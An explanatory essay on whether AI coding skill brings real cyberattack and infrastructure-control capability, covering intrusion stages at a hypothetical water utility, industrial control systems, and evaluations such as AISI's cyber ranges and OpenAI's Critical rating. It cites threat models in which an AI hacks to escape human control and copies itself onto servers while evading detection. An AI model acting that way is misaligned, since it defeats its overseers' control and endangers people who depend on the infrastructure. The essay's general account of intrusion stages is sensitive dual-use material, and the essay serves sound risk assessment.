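# Where coding skill falls short of offensive cyber power and power over infrastructure

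## What does a damaging cyberattack need besides working code?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into, misuse or disable someone else's computers. Many attacks end in stolen data, fraud or a ransom demand. A few reach the computers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the breakers of a power grid, where an attacker may be able to break machinery or cut off a service that a whole town relies on.

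A cyberattack needs more than working code, and it isn't obvious that an AI system that is good at coding will also have the other things an attack needs. Many people who study the risks of AI expect coding skill (the ability to write, read, debug and repair software, including long projects done without help) to lead to skill at attacks, and skill at attacks to lead to power over infrastructure. They expect this because nearly every attack involves some software, and AI systems have become very good at writing software.

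### The claim that coding skill brings hacking power

The best-known philosophical source for the expectation is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would speed such a machine's rise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of the book, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the machine would use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of world civilisation can do combined, so an AI that matched the best human hackers would fall well short. In the list, he describes how useful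 hacking at that level would be to an AI that sought control, and he does not claim there that a strong programmer is close to that level.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its successive AI models. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the training that teaches the model Agent-1 to code and browse the web on its own will "also make it a good hacker". This claim is narrower than people tend to remember, because the training includes web browsing as well as coding, and being "a good hacker" falls short of controlling a power grid. Later in the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds that the next model, Agent-2, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but how well it would manage this over a period of weeks is "unknown and in doubt".

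Other writers reach a similar worry from different premises. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber-weapons built for armed forces create a credible path to catastrophe. The essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, bases its case on the number of AIs rather than their genius. It argues that a vast population of AIs without bodies should alarm us, just as we would be alarmed by a vast population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the Internet alone.

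*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the general inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom points out that humans gained enormous power after a small increase in brain size. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and brought no such power. Both arguments are very abstract. We can be more concrete about hacking, because security specialists have described in some detail what attackers have to do.

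### An exploit, an intrusion and a hold on infrastructure

"Hacking" covers at least three different achievements, and the claim gets some of its force from running them together.

One part of a cyberattack is writing an exploit. According to Schneier on Security's *The Coming AI Hackers*, a modern application generally contains hundreds if not thousands of programming mistakes, and most of them never cause problems. Some are vulnerabilities, mistakes that an attacker can trigger on purpose and gain something from. An exploit is the code or input that triggers one. Writing exploits is the part of hacking closest to ordinary programming, because the attacker reads software, works out why it fails, and can usually check the result on their own machine.

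To complete an intrusion, an attacker has to get into a particular organisation's network and stay there long enough to do something. An exploit may help, but it isn't enough on its own, and it is useless if the organisation doesn't run the flawed software. Nor is an exploit always necessary. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes an attacker who finds valid credentials for a company's remote-access system and logs in.

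Lasting leverage over infrastructure requires still more. The attacker must be able to affect a service that people depend on, at a time of the attacker's choosing, and keep that ability while the owners try to remove it. The Havex campaign broke into many industrial sites with no known physical effect. For at least three years, its operators used malware to collect sensitive data and network layouts from thousands of sites around the world. Assante and Lee consider it a generally successful intrusion, but as of 2015 they knew of no documented attempt to go on to disrupt the equipment. This is limited evidence of how hard that step is, because the operators may never have wanted to break anything, and Assante and Lee note that spying is often more worthwhile than destruction.

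### The stages of an intrusion, at a small water utility

Suppose a small town's water utility has an office and a treatment plant. The office runs on information technology (IT), the computers, servers and networks that store and move data such as bills, e-mail and maintenance records. The plant runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment.

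Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) sit at the bottom of the OT. A PLC is a rugged computer that continuously repeats one short cycle. It reads a sensor, such as one measuring the water level in a tank, compares the reading with the target in its program, and switches a pump on or off. Operators follow the readings on a screen, and an engineer changes the PLC's program from a dedicated workstation. The controllers, sensors, operator screens and the software that connects them make up the utility's industrial control system (ICS).

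A careful utility segments its network, putting barriers between the office and industrial systems so that a breach of one does not open the other. Assante and Lee illustrate this with the Purdue model, a standard diagram that divides an industrial network into a stack of zones: the business network at the top, then a buffer zone, then the servers and screens that supervise the process, and at the bottom the controllers and machines. According to the research paper *Webs of Deception*, many small organisations of this kind also divide their staff, with separate teams with distinct cultures looking after IT and industrial control systems (ICS).

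In 2011 three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin described an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of seven stages that the attacker must complete and the defender can interrupt at any point. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour, groups that behaviour by what the attacker is trying to achieve. A simplified version with five stages is enough for the water utility.

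The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning from outside which suppliers the utility uses, who works there, and which of its systems can be reached from the Internet. Much of this requires no contact with the target, since organisations and their staff publish a good deal about themselves.

Initial access is the first foothold inside the network. It might be the computer of a billing clerk who opened a malicious attachment, or a remote-access account whose password the attacker has. Assante and Lee describe the choice of method as a trade-off between effort, likelihood of success and risk of detection. The attacker then needs a channel for sending instructions and receiving data. Capable attackers set up several, so that losing one doesn't end the operation.

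The clerk's computer is probably worth little in itself. Lateral movement means going from it to other machines on the same network, usually using credentials and information picked up on the way. In a segmented utility, this movement stops at the boundary of the works unless the attacker finds a legitimate connection across it. Some victims of the Havex malware, for example, allowed Internet access only from the business side of their networks. The malware still reached the lower zones because the attackers had tampered with software installers on equipment vendors' websites, and engineers carried the files across themselves.

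Persistence is the ability to remain in a system after a restart, a changed password or a partial clean-up. In practice, attackers establish it early and again on each important machine, so it is more an ongoing task than a fourth step. LMU's *Cyber Kill Chain* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a remote-access tool on an engineering workstation. Persistence also includes removing traces and defending a foothold against the people sent to remove it.

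The effect is what the attacker wants to achieve. In an attack on the utility's office systems, that may be stealing customer records or locking the billing system until the utility pays.

Only some of the work in a cyberattack is programming. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose examining each stage of an attack for bottlenecks, where the attacker faces significant hurdles and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. They measure the difficulty of a stage by the time, labour and specialised knowledge it requires, and by how hard it is to repeat the attack at scale. Part of their argument supports the claim that coding skill brings hacking power. Finding an unknown vulnerability can take experts months, which has kept weaker attackers out, so an AI that could do it with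 little effort would remove a real barrier. But they also found that the AI tests of early 2025 concentrated on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and covered evasion, concealment and persistence much less, so a high score was little evidence of ability in those other parts of an attack.

The research organisation RAND likewise grades attackers on a scale that combines skill with other resources. As AI 2027's *Security Forecast* reproduces it, the lowest grade is a hobbyist with up to $1,000, several days, and no infrastructure or inside access prepared beforehand. The next is a professional, or a capable group making a low-priority attempt, with up to $10,000, several weeks and some infrastructure of their own.

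### The second stage that industrial targets add

The five stages make up the whole attack on the office, but in Assante and Lee's model they are only Stage 1 of an attack on the treatment works. An attacker who wants a particular physical result there must also complete a second stage, because every industrial system is shaped by the process it runs. Two utilities may use the same make of controller for different pumps, with different limits and different safety equipment. Reaching the controllers at one of them is not enough to know what a changed command will do there.

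In Stage 2, the attacker first develops a capability for one specific installation and one intended effect. This work normally happens outside the defenders' network, using data copied during Stage 1, so they have little chance of noticing it.

Assante and Lee argue that attackers must then test the capability on systems with a similar or identical configuration if it is to be at all reliable. For the more serious effects, this can mean buying real industrial equipment, and they think governments might notice such purchases even where the target could not. Even a crude attempt to overload a system needs some testing. Because of this testing, months may pass between the two stages, although they write only of a "significant lag".

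In the last stage, delivery, the attacker brings the capability into the plant, installs it or alters existing functions, and triggers it. The attacker may also have to take supporting actions at the same time, such as showing operators false readings to persuade them that all is normal.

How much of this an attacker needs depends on the result they want. Assante and Lee rank simple disruption as easiest, manipulating the process in a designed way as much harder, and being able to do it again after the first attack as harder still. At the water utility, operators might lose sight of the tank levels while the pumps run as before, which is a nuisance and possibly a danger but doesn't give the intruder control of the pumps. An intruder who doesn't understand the system can still do harm. Some industrial equipment is so sensitive that merely trying to find out which devices are on the network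 can interrupt its communications, and Assante and Lee worry that a state's spies could accidentally cause an incident this way.

The model is limited as evidence because it was made to help defenders and rests on two worked cases. Only one of them, Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, went through both stages. Attackers can also shorten or skip Stage 1 where a utility has connected its controllers directly to the Internet, or where a supplier has already lost the relevant files. Assante and Lee believe that an industrial network is easier to defend than an office network if it is well designed, and their belief depends heavily on that condition.

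### Four gaps

Benthall's argument about self-improving machines also applies to hacking, which he treats as partly a problem of prediction because the attacker has to foresee how a network will respond. A system can improve its predictions by calculating faster or more accurately, but it also needs data about the thing it predicts, and to get that data it has to interact with the outside world. For an attacker, that means interacting with the utility, including its staff, defenders and pumps.

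A gap here means something a real attack needs that writing good code does not by itself provide. Four gaps matter most. The first is tacit knowledge, the operational know-how that attackers have gained by practice and never fully written down. The second is access, a way into the particular network and across its internal boundaries. The third is stealth, which keeps defenders from discovering the attackers, their tools or their intentions before the work is done. The fourth applies to industrial targets and is called process comprehension, which means knowing the control system and the physical process behind it well enough to predict what a changed command will do.

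## How can one tell whether a gap closes along with coding skill?

New AI models usually write better code than earlier ones, and they usually score better on hacking tests too. Both skills can improve without one causing the other, so better coding may not remove the obstacles that attackers still face. For example, attackers who use newer models might go undetected more often because staying hidden is mostly programming, or because developers trained the models on both skills. The models might also be no better at hiding, and the attackers might have learned to pick victims who aren't watching. These explanations lead to different forecasts for each of the four gaps, and some observations can help distinguish between them.

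### What a gap might turn out to be

An apparent gap in another skill may really be a gap in coding skill. Suppose staying hidden only required writing a program that the victim's security software fails to recognise. Then two models with equal coding scores should hide equally well, even if their developers trained them differently, and further training on code alone should make a model better at hiding. The way a model fails is also evidence, since a model that fails because it mistyped a command will probably improve as its coding does, but one that fails because it acted at a bad moment may not.

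Closing a gap may instead require a different ability, which improves alongside coding because the models are trained on both. Developers train a large model on text about nearly everything and then on many kinds of task, so a newer model tends to be better at both law and chemistry, although neither helps much with the other. Scores on two such abilities rise together from one generation to the next, but diverge when a developer changes the training for only one. The distinction may hardly matter for forecasting next year's models, since the gap closes either way. It matters a lot to a developer who wants to keep improving a model's code while holding back its skill at attacks, which is possible only if the two abilities are separable.

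Attackers may also bypass a gap without closing it. They choose a victim against whom they don't need the missing ability, or they try so often that a low chance of success is enough. For example, an attacker who can't get into a well-run water utility may find another that has connected its controllers directly to the Internet. One can test for this by assigning the target. If an attacker does well when free to choose any utility but badly when assigned a particular one, the gap is still there.

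Finally, a gap may be a separate bottleneck, meaning that it stays the same size when coding skill improves and nothing else changes. The test is whether better coding alone gets the attacker any further. A perfect programmer with no drawings of a treatment plant, for example, still doesn't know which valve feeds which tank. Strictly, this definition also covers abilities that improve through the same training as coding, since better coding isn't what improves them. In practice, though, those gaps can shrink as coding improves, because the training improves both. A bottleneck is more likely to last if closing it requires something that general training can't supply, such as a valid password or measurements from one particular plant.

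The answer can differ between parts of the same gap, so it makes more sense to apply these tests to each part than to "access" or "stealth" as a whole. For example, gaining access through flawed software is close to programming, but gaining it by deceiving a billing clerk is not.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Imagine an attack with six stages, all of which must succeed. Four are coding work, and an AI gets through each of them with probability 0.7. The other two are access and stealth, at 0.3 each. These numbers are invented. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each stage, where each number means the chance of passing that stage once the earlier ones have succeeded:

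0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

The table shows what happens when some of the stages improve. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of thirty independent tries succeeds.

| Each coding stage | Access and stealth, each | Whole attack | At least one success in 30 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.2% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 7.3% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 9.0% | 94% |
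| 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.6% | 93% |

With coding at 0.95, the attack succeeds more than three times as often as before, although access and stealth haven't changed, so someone who saw only the overall success rate could easily believe that every gap was closing. Better coding alone can raise the total to at most 9%, which is 0.3 × 0.3. Doubling the chances of access and stealth, with coding still at 0.7, achieves almost as much and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

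Repeated tries also help the attacker. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 7.3% and thirty tries, this is about 90%. So a criminal who is willing to settle for any one of thirty similar companies has a good chance of success even while access and stealth are still poor. Better code makes this approach more effective, since at the original 2.2%, at least one of thirty tries would succeed only about half the time.

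Thirty tries against one utility, however, aren't independent, because whatever stopped the first try will often stop the second. Suppose the 0.3 for access means that three utilities in ten have a way in that this attacker can use, and the other seven don't. The attacker still has about a 90% chance of at least one success against thirty different utilities, but at most a 30% chance against a single utility, however many tries there are, because a utility with no way in on the first try probably won't have one on later tries.

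A failed try may also alert the staff, who then change passwords, repair the flaw and watch more closely. If each failure halves the next try's chance of success, thirty tries starting at 7.3% have about a 14% chance of at least one success, and nearly all of that comes from the first four. Tries against separate targets aren't fully independent either, because when a software maker repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the repair is safe from it.

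Speed has a similar limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If code work makes up 40% of the time an attack takes and comes to take no time at all, the other 60% remains, so the whole attack goes at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times faster. A ten-week operation would then take six weeks. Most of the gain comes early, because making code work ten times faster already makes the whole attack 1.56 times faster.

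The limit applies to a single operation with a fixed plan. An AI that runs many operations in parallel can still get much more done in total. Easier coding may also change the plan, for instance if the attacker writes software to do some of the remaining 60%.

### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stages

The invented numbers don't show which stages are weak in real attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to find out in March 2025, starting from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries, that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The attackers wanted help with tasks such as researching published flaws, adding encryption to existing malware, making a fraudulent business e-mail more persuasive, and finding the sensitive documents in a large collection. These requests show where attackers wanted help, but not how often the help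 was any good.

From these records and from accounts of past breaches, Rodriguez and colleagues put together a "basket" of typical attacks, by analogy with the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They write of seven attack chains, although they list only six:

- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic;
- interception of traffic between two parties;
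- injection of commands into a website's database;
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws still unknown to the people who could repair them.

To find the bottlenecks in each chain, they used Mandiant's detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They propose that evaluators then build a test for each costly stage and score how much an AI reduces the attacker's costs. This is more useful than asking whether a coding model can "hack", because a model can make one stage much cheaper and have no effect on the next.

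Two of the difficult stages of a zero-day attack, finding the flaw and building a reliable exploit, are programming tasks. But the attacker must also keep the flaw secret, strike before a patch is released, and choose the targets where the attack will have the most effect. An attacker who wants to intercept traffic first needs a position on the network between the two parties. Malware has to reach the victim, survive a security scan, and keep a hidden channel open to its operators. Coding is a large part of only some of these tasks.

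The basket is less useful for industrial targets. Rodriguez and colleagues classify Stuxnet as a zero-day attack, a category that covers how it spread but not what its makers had to know about centrifuges. None of the bottlenecks they list concerns a physical process.

In the paper's tests, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of 50 challenges, with 30 commands allowed per attempt. Those scores are now out of date, but the pattern of failures is still useful. The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which covers what an attacker does to avoid discovery, but only 6.25% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. One reason the paper gives is that the operational security tasks didn't usually require a long run of faultless commands. A score for stealth can therefore depend partly on how little exact typing the task requires.

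Rodriguez and colleagues sort the common failures into two groups. In one, the model made simple mistakes, such as inventing an option that a tool doesn't have. In the other, it fell back on generic attacks or kept trying small variations on the same plan. Better coding skill should fix the simple mistakes, but it is less clear that it would fix the poor planning, which they think helps explain the low scores on harder challenges.

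### Cyber and software skill rise at about the same rate

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most direct evidence that hacking and coding skill improve together. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks at 80% reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

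METR, a research non-profit, estimates the same kind of horizon for software engineering. AISI calculates from METR's data that this horizon doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period.

The difference between 4.7 and 4.2 months is too small to mean much, because AISI's own figure moved between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. The figure is also uncertain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others, and only six tasks last eight hours or more. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

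Matching trends in coding and hacking skill can't by themselves show whether one ability causes the other or both have a shared cause. One would expect the trends to match if hacking were simply a kind of coding, but also if the two were quite different abilities that both improved as developers gave models more computing power, more training and longer reasoning. Children's feet and vocabularies, for example, grow together because both depend on age, although neither causes the other.

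Part of the similarity comes from the choice of tasks. AISI's narrow suite, the one behind the 4.7 months, tests skills such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does and how. That is software work, so one would expect progress on it to keep pace with METR's results. The tasks are also self-contained, so they don't require breaking into a real organisation or hiding from its defenders. AISI's larger cyber ranges, which imitate office networks, also have no defenders and start after initial access. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities will carry over to defended, real-world systems.

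Two time horizons can also both double every few months, at the same rate, and still differ greatly in length. If one is an hour and the other a minute, and both keep doubling at that rate, the first will stay sixty times as long as the second.

Models that depart from the pattern are more informative. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, may be one. AISI found it well above the previous trend on cyber tasks, yet adding it to METR's software data shortens the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. Its hacking may have improved faster than its coding, but the difference may also mean very little, because the two organisations test slightly different sets of models. Mythos Preview also completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so the suite can no longer measure how far above the trend it is.

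An even better test would be to change the training for one ability and measure the effect on the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber comes close to this. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes it as a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, against 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship. So specialised work on a model seems to add some skill even in exploit writing, which is close to programming, though the difference is modest. I would expect a wider difference, if anywhere, in the parts of an attack that look less like code, which neither ExploitGym nor AISI's narrow suite was built to measure.

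### What OpenAI's Critical level covers

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The name suggests that most of the gaps have closed, so the criteria for that level are worth examining.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of worthwhile flaws. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

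- It can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Either condition is enough, although the two are very different. A model can meet the first by writing exploits, but to meet the second it has to complete an intrusion, which requires access and usually some stealth.

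OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the decision in words close to the first condition, saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access". This wording assumes that Astra already has access, and getting it is the difficult part of the access gap.

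Most of the evidence concerns exploits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, working copies of the software and standard research tools, and they supervised it without contributing ideas. After 29 hours Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. These results bear directly on the first condition. But the browser exploit takes effect when the browser opens a particular file, and in a real attack the attacker has to get somebody to open it.

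Irregular, an outside security company, tested more of the attack chain. Astra averaged 100% on the company's short challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evasion. Rodriguez and colleagues found the reverse in 2025, when evasion was the easier part. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that exploit writing has improved faster than evasion.

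Astra solved nine of ten longer scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the second is closer to the odds for an attacker who gets only one attempt. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The Critical definition partly covers tacit knowledge, one of the four gaps. A model that works without human guidance must have some of a vulnerability researcher's craft, but an operation needs other crafts too. The second condition involves access, while the first does so only where an exploit happens to open a way in. OpenAI puts successful social engineering, meaning the deception of people, under Long-range Autonomy, a separate category that it studies but doesn't grade in the same way.

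Neither condition mentions stealth, though OpenAI has mentioned it in at least one explanation of the lower level, describing a High model as one that might meaningfully assist with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". The wording may change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

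Neither condition requires process comprehension. OpenAI lists the hacking of industrial systems among the harms that could follow, reasoning that a model able to exploit all software could cause a catastrophe. But a model can reach the Critical level without ever predicting what a pump will do, and testing AI systems on industrial controllers takes a separate benchmark, such as PLCBench.

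## Does know-how that nobody writes down still hold AI attackers back?

Experienced intruders know things that no manual contains, such as which of forty neglected computers is worth an afternoon's work. AI systems learn mostly from text, so we might expect them to lack this tacit knowledge however well they code. The strength of that argument depends on why nobody wrote the knowledge down.

### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

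The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but they can't tell a stranger how to do it. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on the same sort of knowledge when they sense that a problem is worth pursuing before they can say why.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a practical example in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them managed it from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

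- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or never found the time.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. A learner can read the physics of balance and still fall off the bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and changes with it. Cycling in traffic, for example, takes a sense of what drivers in that city will put up with. Collins thinks people get this only by living among others who have it, and he doubts that machines can get it any other way.

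Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who used computer simulations but didn't fully trust them. Knowing when a simulation was close enough to reality took judgement, which designers built up over years by working beside older colleagues and comparing predictions with the results of nuclear tests. Written designs gave outsiders only limited help. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from their spies but still had to work out a great deal themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped for long enough, and the last designers died without successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, and anyone reinventing them would have to redo much of the original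 work.

### What an intruder knows from practice

An attacker with a foothold in the small water utility's office network would need this kind of know-how for at least three parts of the work.

The attacker has to judge which leads to follow. A network may contain an old file server, a shared account and a dozen machines with minor flaws, most of which are dead ends. Someone who has been inside many networks has a sense of where busy administrators cut corners. This is largely relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Security firms publish long accounts of past intrusions, and a model trained on thousands of them may have learned much of this knowledge.

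A tool that works on an ordinary computer can also fail on an old or oddly configured one, with an error message that points to the wrong cause. An expert may recognise the symptom from years ago. Someone without that experience has to find the cause by experiment. That is debugging, so this kind of tacit knowledge is about as close to coding skill as any.

Knowing when to stop is the hardest of the three to learn from text. The attacker may need to abandon a lead after two days of work, or leave with the files already copied because one more search would alert the staff. These decisions draw on collective knowledge because they depend on what the defenders are likely to notice and what the attacker's employer or customers want.

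Hacking requires little somatic knowledge, meaning physical skill learned through practice, because nearly all of an intrusion is done at a keyboard. The argument that unwritten know-how holds AI back is therefore weaker for hacking than for work at a laboratory bench.

### The case for relearning by trial

A good reply to the argument from tacit knowledge, at least for digital work, is that attackers can learn by trial and error. They see results immediately, and a failed attempt usually sets them back very little. Nuclear bomb designers had few chances to learn this way, since the United States carried out just over a thousand tests in nearly fifty years and each was a major undertaking. An AI system can run a thousand small experiments on a copy of a program in an afternoon and reset the copy whenever it breaks.

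Developers use the same property in training. They give a model a very large number of tasks that a computer can check, and they reinforce whatever led to success. A model can learn skills this way that no text contains and that, like Polanyi's expert, it couldn't describe. A human expert passes on a craft slowly, to a few apprentices, but developers can pass on everything a model has learned by copying its weights (the numbers in which its training is stored), including skills that nobody can describe.

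Learning by trial and error has limits. It depends on clear feedback, which is often missing in someone else's live network. If nothing happens after a risky step, the staff may not have noticed, or they may be watching to see what comes next. Failed attempts also become riskier once there are defenders who react to them. And what a model learns by practising on artificial networks may not apply to a water utility's network after twenty years of improvised repairs.

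If the reply is right, AI systems should be good at following leads and repairing tools when answers come quickly, even on problems nobody has shown them how to solve. They should do less well when answers are slow, ambiguous or known only to other people.

### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber ranges, which are purpose-built networks for running and measuring attacks safely, allow a partial test. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker's objective is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps in nine groups and runs across many machines.

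AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck, although the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete.

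Models kept making progress as AISI let them use more text, up to its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected them to get further with a higher limit. That would make sense if the models were working partly by trial and error, since more tokens leave room for more failed tries.

But AISI built The Last Ones with a route for the attacker to find, so a model needed less judgement than a real intruder does. Each dead end implied that the route lay elsewhere, whereas an intruder on a real network can't be sure that a route exists. The range also had no defenders, so a model lost nothing by setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could do the same to well-defended ones.

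### Zero Energy

AISI's next result came much closer to a test of tacit knowledge. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for its corporate, management and research computers. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The models were given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research domain.

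AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that "it was solved the first time we used it".

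In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 that it completed. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. That difference is far too large to be luck, but twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model never fails. A model with a true success rate as low as 78% would still solve all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

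The runs were cheap. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels. Engadget reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' behaviour matters more here than their score. AISI says in its technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the models couldn't look up a solution or ask anyone. They had either learned the know-how they used in training or worked it out during the tests. Choosing leads and repairing tools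 are two of the three skills that looked tacit at the water utility, and both Astra models evidently had enough of each for this network.

The reason GPT-5.6 Sol failed is less clear. On short, separate tasks the two generations are fairly close. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 100% in both for GPT-6 Astra. But small differences compound over a long chain of steps. If each of thirty independent steps had an 85% chance of success, all thirty would succeed less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked some research skill that its successors have, or it may have made too many ordinary mistakes along the chain. Either explanation counts against the view that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier, because newer models overcame the obstacle within a generation or two, without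 a human expert teaching them the route.

The results also don't show that better coding caused the improvement, because training on attacks or on long tasks of any kind might have helped as much.

AISI attached many caveats to its results, and most of them appear in Help Net Security's account:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond.
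- AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections, which didn't work properly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, no real users and no clutter of old systems.
- A mistake in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials.

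Other caveats suggest that the results may understate what AI can do. AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post).

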